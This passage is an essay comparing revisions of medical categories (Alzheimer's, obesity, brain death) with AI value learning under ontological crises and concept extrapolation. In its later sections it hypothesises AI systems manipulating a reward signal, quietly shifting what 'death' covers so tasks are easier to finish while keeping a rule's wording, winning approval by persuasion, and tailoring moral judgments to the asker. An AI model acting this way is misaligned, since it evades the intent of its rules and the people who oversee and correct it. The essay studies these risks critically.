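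Nobody has yet shown that treating people at this stage keeps them well. In the largest completed trial, more than 1,100 healthy older people with amyloid received the antibody solanezumab or a placebo for about four and a half years. The drug did not slow their decline, according to results reported in 2023. Solanezumab removes little plaque, so the result does not show whether newer drugs will work. Lilly is testing one of these, donanemab, in people without symptoms in its TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial, which Redacción Médica still listed as under way. The company is also studying remternetug, an antibody that can be injected under the skin. Psychiatric Times' *Updates on Remternetug for Alzheimer Disease* reports that the remternetug trial uses a blood test to find participants with no or only mild impairment, and that Lilly designed it with family doctors in mind.

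Of 100 women like the 70-year-old with amyloid alone, about 25 would develop Alzheimer's dementia without treatment. If doctors gave all 100 an antibody like those in these trials, the other 75 or so would get little or no benefit, and such antibodies can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Treatment might still be worthwhile if it prevented most of the 25 cases at a small risk, and doctors could conclude this under either definition of the disease. The American workgroup says it would reconsider its advice against testing if a drug proved effective in healthy people, and the IWG says a well-tolerated drug could justify treating people at a lower level of risk.

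### Obesity: a vote and a commission

The sign of obesity is visible from the start, but people have argued over whether obesity is a disease at all. Doctors usually define it as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. Doctors who rely on it can therefore classify a healthy person with a BMI of 32 as obese and overlook someone with a BMI of 27 who carries enough fat around their organs to damage them.

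In June 2013 the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to recognise obesity as a disease. Its own Council on Science and Public Health had studied the question for a year and advised against it. The council thought nobody could settle the matter without an agreed definition of disease, and that BMI was too crude for a diagnosis. It also worried that the label would turn a third of Americans into patients and encourage drugs and surgery over lifestyle changes. Supporters answered that doctors were neglecting a condition that shortened lives, and that insurers would be more willing to pay to treat a disease. They compared obesity with lung cancer, which is a disease even if the patient chose to smoke.

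Like the psychiatrists in 1973, the delegates voted partly on the consequences they wanted the word to have. Some of those consequences did not follow. A 2003 law kept Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, from paying for weight-loss drugs, and the AMA had no power to change it. In 2024 Medicare agreed to pay for the weight-loss drug Wegovy for patients who already had heart disease, because the drug had been shown to prevent heart attacks and strokes in such patients, but it still did not cover the drug for patients with obesity alone.

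The effect on stigma was also mixed. Crystal Hoyt and colleagues reported in 2014 that obese people who read an article describing obesity as a disease were more satisfied with their bodies than those who read standard advice on weight. But they also cared less about dieting and chose a higher-calorie sandwich from a menu. The experiments were short and used hypothetical meals, but they suggest that calling obesity a disease can relieve people of blame and, for the same reason, weaken their belief that they can do anything about their weight.

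In January 2025 a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, led by the surgeon Francesco Rubino, proposed replacing the single category of obesity with two. Doctors would first confirm excess fat, normally by measuring the waist as well as BMI, or by measuring body fat directly. A person has clinical obesity, which the commission considers a disease, if the fat is already impairing an organ or seriously limiting daily life, for example by causing breathlessness, heart failure or knee pain with stiffness. Someone with excess fat whose organs still work normally has preclinical obesity. The commission does not consider her ill, though she may need advice and monitoring, and sometimes treatment to reduce her risk.

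Researchers later applied the commission's definition to about 300,000 participants in All of Us, an American health study, and published the results in October 2025. The share with obesity rose from 42.9 per cent under the BMI definition to 68.6 per cent, mostly because the new definition included people with a BMI below 30 whose other measurements, such as waist size, showed excess fat. But only about 36 per cent of participants had clinical obesity, the form the commission counts as a disease. If the AMA's vote classified everyone with a BMI of 30 or more as having a disease, the commission's definition would reduce the number of people with the disease, even though it counts far more people as obese.

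Critics of the commission worried that insurers would refuse to pay for drugs until the fat had done some damage. The objection has force, since a patient who wants to avoid heart failure gains little if she qualifies for treatment only once she has it. The commission did allow for treating preclinical obesity when the risk is high. Whether an insurer pays for this will depend on whether it reads "preclinical" as "not yet ill" or "in the early stages of an illness".

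### Suffering, or a process worth treating early

The commission's distinction between the two kinds of obesity looks much like the IWG's distinction between risk and disease. Both require evidence of present harm before a doctor calls someone ill. But the commission also counts harm that a patient may not feel. Raised blood pressure caused by excess fat can count towards clinical obesity, and most people with high blood pressure notice nothing. The IWG requires cognitive problems that a test can measure and that the patient or her family has usually noticed. The American workgroup requires only evidence of a protein, even if the patient has no symptoms or loss of function.

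Doctors stopped requiring suffering for a diagnosis long before these definitions. They diagnose high blood pressure, early diabetes and small tumours in people who feel perfectly well, and few patients object. These diagnoses seem to be acceptable because doctors can usually do something useful with them. A person with high blood pressure can take a cheap pill that lowers her chance of a stroke. A healthy person with amyloid has no approved treatment, and the diagnosis brings her worry and perhaps a refusal from an insurer. *An analytic framework for conceptualisations of disease* warns that some definitions of Alzheimer's disease can lead to "diseasisation", which means turning too many conditions into diseases.

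Jack and colleagues try to keep both meanings by separating disease, the harmful process, from illness, the signs and symptoms it produces. The distinction is clear enough for scientists, who can say that a healthy woman of 70 has a disease without being ill. It is harder to maintain among the public, because most people take "Alzheimer's" to mean dementia, as the workgroup concedes. The workgroup proposes to correct this through education, which may work in time, as people have learned that HIV infection is different from AIDS. But doctors gave those two conditions different names, while the workgroup wants one name for both a protein in a healthy brain and the dementia that may follow.

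The American definition of Alzheimer's disease includes people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Such a person needs no care and has lost no ability, so hardly any of the duties that people usually owe to the ill apply to her. Her diagnosis mainly makes her a candidate for research and, if the trials succeed, for treatment. That is a legitimate reason to have a category, but calling her "at risk" would serve it almost as well and would frighten fewer people. A successful trial would give a healthy 70-year-old a good reason to be tested for amyloid. If she had it, she could take the drug to avoid becoming ill, as people take statins, whether or not her doctor called her condition a disease.

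## What the cases suggest about AI systems that learn human values

Two groups of specialists can agree about what a woman's amyloid scan shows and still disagree about whether she has Alzheimer's disease. An AI system could have the same difficulty with anything it values. Its goals refer to things in its model of the world, such as patients, deaths or injuries. If it adopts a better model, that model may not contain those things, or may have three categories where the old one had two. The system would then predict events better but might no longer be able to tell what its goals require.

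De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The region is as warm as before, but the goal no longer refers to anything in the agent's model.

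A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build the agent care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may learn to manipulate it.

### Mapping new states to old ones

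De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. A function U gives every state of the old model a value. He looks for a map, φ, from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. The value of a new state x is then U(φ(x)), or an average weighted by probability if x maps to several old states.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program produced roughly this translation:

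| New location | Corresponding old location | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. To find the map, the program translated a new state into the old model, used that model to predict what a move would do, translated the result back and compared it with the new model's prediction. It did the same in the other direction, and also compared what the agent would see. It then adjusted the maps to minimize the differences. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

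The ventilated patient shows a deeper limit of de Blanc's method. Suppose the old model has only the states "alive" and "dead", and the new one adds a warm body with a heartbeat and no brain function. "Alive" correctly predicts the pulse, and "dead" predicts that the patient will never speak again. The method would match the new state to whichever mixture of the old ones predicts best, so the answer would depend on whether the agent's sensors mostly recorded pulses or conversations. That is a poor way to decide whether doctors should go on treating someone. The method works in the corridor because the right end is easy to recognise in both models.

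De Blanc ended by recommending that researchers study how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes. The revisions in medicine and law are evidence of how people do this, although they show more about what committees, courts and voters did than about what happens in a single mind.

### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that if something valuable turns out to be made of something else, people should by default value the second thing as they valued the first. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and go on valuing it, rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist and stop caring.

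Yudkowsky presents this as a recommendation about values because logic does not require it. Someone who has stopped valuing heat is as consistent as someone who now values moving particles, so a confused person cannot choose between the two responses by consistency alone.

Heat is an easy case because one physical thing replaces the old idea. Yudkowsky acknowledges harder cases. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth, they would have to decide, after learning that the two differ, whether both still mattered. "Dead" was a similar case because it covered the end of heartbeat, of bodily integration and of consciousness. Under the principle, people should still care about death after ventilators separate these losses, but it doesn't determine which loss they should care about.

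He also describes going back to the liking behind a moral theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory about its value. If they then learned that caloric does not exist, it would be more sensible to drop the theory and return to the liking for warmth that had led to it than to look for the most similar thing, perhaps electricity.

The theory that the brain integrates the body resembles the caloric theory of heat. When the integration theory failed, the President's Council on Bioethics looked for a similar biological theory and proposed one based on the organism's vital work. Going back would mean asking what people cared about before anyone offered them a theory. Many probably cared that the patient would never wake, but a definition of death based on that would also include vegetative patients. Yudkowsky is unsure how much to discard.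 He observes that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery, so people who discarded every moral belief with a doubtful history could lose some of their best ones.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Some AI researchers have used the redefinition of death as a precedent. It is the first example in *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction to an approach developed by co-author Stuart Armstrong. In the example, an imagined police AI has learned that death means a stopped heart, so it arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. The paper uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together, such as a stopped heart and a decaying brain, no longer do. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

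Armstrong has described the aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values". This is more realistic than expecting the AI to find a complete set of values already in people's heads, but it leaves open who decides what is reasonable.

The police example is also the easier case. Everyone agrees that a patient whose heart stops during surgery and who walks about the next day was not dead. The ventilated patient has a beating heart but a brain that has stopped for good, and people who know both facts still disagree about whether the patient is dead. Franklin and colleagues mention brain death as the updated definition without discussing the dispute over it.

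The same gap appears in Franklin and colleagues' examples from machine learning. Researchers trained a program to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. X-rays of untreated patients would expose this mistake, because whether a lung has collapsed is a matter of fact. They therefore recommend varied tests and continual retraining on new data. But for a disputed concept, somebody has to label the new data. A system retrained on the answers in the Ohio survey would learn to count some coma patients who may recover as dead.

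### Would a better learner find the same categories?

In *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a version of the hypothesis that intelligent systems naturally arrive at the same categories as people. If they did, nobody would have to translate values between models. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make almost no difference to anything far away. The concept "tree" keeps the information that does, so many systems that need to predict the world efficiently will learn it. Wentworth thinks "human" is the same kind of concept and that human values are part of the information it carries. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that many systems trained only to predict would represent human values in some simple form.

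But he gave only about a 10 per cent chance that AI would turn out well by this route. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain all the information about her values, but nobody could pick them out. Even if a system represents values in a simple form, training must still make it pursue them rather than whatever earns approval.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is certain to translate into another's. Two agents make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them by different hidden variables. The first agent's variable can always be calculated from the second's, whatever explanation the second uses, only if it meets two conditions:

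- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the variable, one observation gives no further information about the others.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. It can be measured from any large enough part of the gas, and once it is known, the motion of particles in one part doesn't help predict their motion in a distant part. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent could use a single observation as its variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be calculable from that observation alone.

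Before ventilators, "dead" roughly met these conditions too. A few minutes after a patient lost pulse, breathing or brain function, a physician could infer that the other two were gone as well. The ventilator ended this redundancy, because a pulse no longer showed that the brain was working. Wentworth and Lorell's result allows for small errors, but these are averaged over all cases. Brain-dead patients on ventilators are rare, so two systems could agree almost perfectly about who is dead and still disagree about every one of these patients.

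Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a concept meeting their conditions does not always exist. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the wider research programme, criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. The hypothesis is plausible for trees and temperature. It also explains why everybody could use the word "dead" without difficulty until the 1950s, but it gives little reason to expect agreement after that.

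### Learning what people believe as well as what they want

A system that learns values by watching people can also go wrong before its own model changes. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Suppose a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

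Their formal analysis puts a limit on how much such a machine could lose, compared with one that takes her beliefs into account:

γR / (1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest reward available in one step. D is the largest difference between what an action does and what she expects it to do. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. If R is 1 and D is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 when γ is 0.5, but 9 when γ is 0.9. A small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large loss when the future is given a lot of weight. The formula gives only the worst case, so the researchers also ran simulations.

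Simulated walkers crossed a grid with shortcuts that some of them did not understand. The standard program assigned high probability to the wrong preferences for those walkers. A program that estimated beliefs and preferences together identified their preferences correctly, even when a walker had reached her preferred goal in only one of three attempts. One hundred people who judged the same routes also took into account what the walker seemed to know.

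A system that learns human values from old texts could misread what the writers valued. In 1958, Arkansas judges wrote that a person who is breathing is not dead. The system might infer that they valued breath itself, but they had probably never had to consider a machine that moved air through a body whose brain had stopped working.

The simulations are less helpful when everyone already has the facts. The walker lacks a piece of information, and her preference is clear once she has it. But Shewmon and Bernat know the same things about brain-dead patients, so even a perfect model of both men's beliefs might not settle whether to count these patients as dead.

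*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) discusses deeper differences, in people's concepts. When they speak of "motion", a follower of Aristotle is explaining changes of quality and a follower of Newton is explaining the paths of projectiles. A young child who thinks a taller glass holds more juice may be unable to agree with an adult on a fair share. People reduce such differences by talking and working together, and the law periodically redefines how values apply in practice. The paper argues that AI systems should be able to take part in this mutual adjustment.

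Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a fixed statement of values cannot be enough for very capable systems, because such systems change the world in which people wrote it. A system might learn that transparency means giving clear explanations, and later become able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" would then split into two concepts that the system's training never distinguished. "Consent" could split in the same way if people approve of an action only because the system has won their trust. Collecting new preferences may not help, since people will express them in the old vocabulary. Spizzirri argues that the danger arises when a specification stops being open to revision.

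The history of medicine supports the first part of this argument better than the last. The American statute on death left the choice of tests open, and the hypothalamus problem shows how far practice can depart from the statute's wording. By contrast, the 14-day limit on embryo research has restrained researchers because it is a fixed number. Spizzirri does not claim that openness is sufficient, and these cases suggest that it also matters who makes the revisions and whom they must convince.

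### Evidence from language models

Experiments with current language models bear on these questions only indirectly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which researchers could read broad moral categories from models' internal activity. It also lists weaknesses, such as models that accept a principle but judge a concrete case differently, or that adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking. A model that adapts in this way might revise its definition of "dead" differently for a transplant surgeon than for a grieving mother.

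*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models make different moral judgements in different languages, with no moral standard that holds across all of them. Some variation would be appropriate for brain death, since Japanese and American law differ. But a model should be able to explain that the law differs, and should not change its view of the same patient because the question is in Japanese.

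It is also unclear what a model's "moral" components respond to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines this in 14 models with pairs of sentences that end in "is morally". The researchers copied the output of small components from one sentence to the other and found some that changed the model's moral answer. They then built controls to test whether these components respond to moral content, to any judgement about what is right or correct, or merely to cue words. The difference matters for world-model change because a component that responds to the word "dead" will keep responding to it after people change whom the word covers.

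A correct classification may not lead to the expected action either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models judged moral responsibility much as people do but systematically disregarded those judgements when allocating scarce medical resources. The gap between judgement and allocation grew when the models reasoned for longer, and the paper interprets it as a stable commitment to fair procedure. Whatever the explanation, to test whether a model had learned the moral point of the word "dead", researchers would have to ask it both whether a patient is dead and what the doctors and the family should now do.

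*Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders* (Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita, 2025) tested the medical knowledge of two models with 57 questions that a relative might ask about a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness. A model could answer all of them correctly without having any view on whether permanent unconsciousness is death.

### Does the point carry over?

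Armstrong's overview, *concept extrapolation key posts*, describes extending concepts as a skill that people have to some degree. The medical cases suggest, though Armstrong does not say so, that a moral concept can survive the failure of its official theory if people remember what the concept is for. Doctors kept diagnosing brain death after Shewmon's findings, and the diagnosis still identified patients who would never wake. An AI system that had learned only the 1981 theory would have had to reclassify many of these patients as alive.

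A sceptic can call this hindsight. If doctors had abandoned brain death in 1998, one could just as easily have claimed that the point of "dead" was to protect every living body, and that it had survived. To guard against hindsight, someone has to write down the duties attached to a word before it is redefined and check them afterwards. By that test, the conclusion holds only in some cases. For example, a declaration of death usually ends treatment, but Adriana Smith's treatment continued after she was declared dead.

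Preserving a concept's function is also not always desirable. Before 1973, the diagnosis of homosexuality helped enforce a norm about how people should live, and psychiatrists were right to abandon that function. An AI system instructed to preserve every function of a concept would have kept this one.

### What knowledge leaves open

Yudkowsky argues in general terms that consistency does not determine which way to rescue a value. A comparison of countries suggests that medical knowledge does not determine it either. British, American and Japanese doctors have access to the same neurology, but their laws can classify the same patient differently. The two Alzheimer's groups also cite many of the same studies but disagree about a definition.

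Better instruments may not change this. In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, Ahmad (2026) considers AI tools that would replace a yes-or-no verdict on an unresponsive patient with a probability that changes over time. He asks how such estimates fit with Islamic law's concepts of clear proof and certainty, and with jurists' refusal to claim knowledge of the soul. Some Shia authorities also give the heartbeat more weight, so a more accurate estimate of consciousness would not address their concern.

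People who disagree about these cases might come to agree if they were fully informed. Scientists still cannot explain how the brain produces consciousness, and some of the disagreement depends on religious beliefs that may be false. The historical cases cannot rule out such agreement, because no one in them was fully informed.

Still, knowledge had a fairly consistent effect in these cases. It ruled out positions that depended on a false claim, such as the claim that every homosexual man was disturbed, which Hooker's study refuted, but it seldom left only one position. An AI system with a better model of the world could reasonably reject a definition that rests on a factual mistake. It would need some other reason to choose among the remaining definitions, and its developers should want to know what that reason is.

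### Keeping a rule while its terms move

Spizzirri describes how a term can split when circumstances change. Organ donation suggests a further danger, which he does not discuss in this form. People bound by a rule can keep its wording but change what its terms cover. Surgeons still follow the dead donor rule, but doctors first read "irreversible" as "permanent", and defenders of normothermic regional perfusion then read "loss of circulation" as loss of circulation to the brain alone.

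An AI system might similarly keep a rule against causing deaths while its concept of death shifted towards whatever let it finish its tasks. This could happen without any intent to evade the rule, because training that rewards finished tasks may also favour concepts that make them easier to finish. Franklin and colleagues describe a related problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a goal once a system tries hard to improve the measure.

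But changing what a term covers is often right. The police AI arrests surgeons because what its terms cover has not changed. So keeping the same words while changing what they cover can be either evasion or sensible interpretation.

It helps to ask whether anyone would have made the change without the benefit it brought. People read "irreversible" as "permanent" before transplantation existed, whereas the narrower reading came into use to defend a new way of retrieving organs. Researchers could test an AI system for this kind of influence more directly by describing the same patient twice, once with a recipient waiting for the heart and once without, and checking whether the system's judgment of whether the patient was dead changed.

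### Acceptance, and how it can mislead

Rane and colleagues want people and machines to adjust their concepts together, but they do not make public acceptance a test of success. The disputes over brain death suggest that it should be part of such a test. Jahi McMath's mother did not believe the word "dead" applied to her daughter, so it gave her no reason to stop caring for her. When many affected people reject a revised concept, it fails to guide some of the people it was meant to guide, even if experts can defend it.

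The danger is that people also accept bad classifications, as some early gay organisations accepted the diagnosis of homosexuality. Sometimes people accept a classification only because they misunderstand it, and misunderstanding was common in the Ohio survey. Embryos and patients without brain function have the most at stake, but they cannot accept or refuse a classification.

AI makes this objection stronger. A system that aims at acceptance has an incentive to persuade people, and Spizzirri's example of consent shows how it could obtain approval that people would not otherwise have given. Agreement to a change is therefore weak evidence in its favor unless people understand the change and can refuse it. Informed refusal is better evidence that something has gone wrong, so the objections that remained after Ludka and colleagues explained brain death deserve more attention than the approval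 of people who had learned nothing about it.

### Where the comparison fails

The members of the Harvard committee could expect doctors to apply their definition of death to them and their families one day. An AI system that revised the definition would not be risking its own life. Shared stakes did not always protect people in the human cases, but psychiatrists listened better once gay colleagues spoke for themselves, which suggests that losing shared stakes is a serious disadvantage.

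Human revisions were also slow. Thirteen years passed between the Harvard report and the final American model statute. In that time, states tried different wordings, and Melanie Bacchiochi's case exposed a fault in one of them. An AI system's categories could change during a single training run, and thousands of copies might apply them before anyone noticed.

The brain-death standard was public, so critics could oppose it. Shewmon published his objections, and families challenged it in court. A category learned by an AI system is not written in a statute, and the people it affects may discover a change only through its consequences. If the system also understands the facts better than they do, they may be unable to tell a good change from a bad one.

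Some revisions could be undone. Alabama's legislature removed most of the effects of the embryo ruling in less than three weeks. A reversal could not undo what had already happened to individuals, such as the removal of a donor's heart, but the institution could still change its rules. Changing course with an AI system depends on whether people keep the ability to correct it and whether its actions have left them anything to restore.

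The human changes were also small in that few words changed meaning at once. While people argued about "dead", words such as "breathing", "pain" and "mother" kept their meanings, so people could explain to one another what was in dispute. De Blanc's quantum agent loses nearly all the terms that define its goals at once, and Armstrong's overview mentions the possibility of having to define human beings in terms of quantum fields. The medical cases offer some guidance for a system that learns about a new kind of patient, but very little for one whose new model lacks the concept of a patient.

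Historians cannot repeat 1968 without the demand for transplant hearts to see whether the committee would still have called these patients dead. Developers can run this kind of test on an AI system. They can give one copy a new fact and an incentive, give another copy only the fact, and compare how the two classify the same patient.
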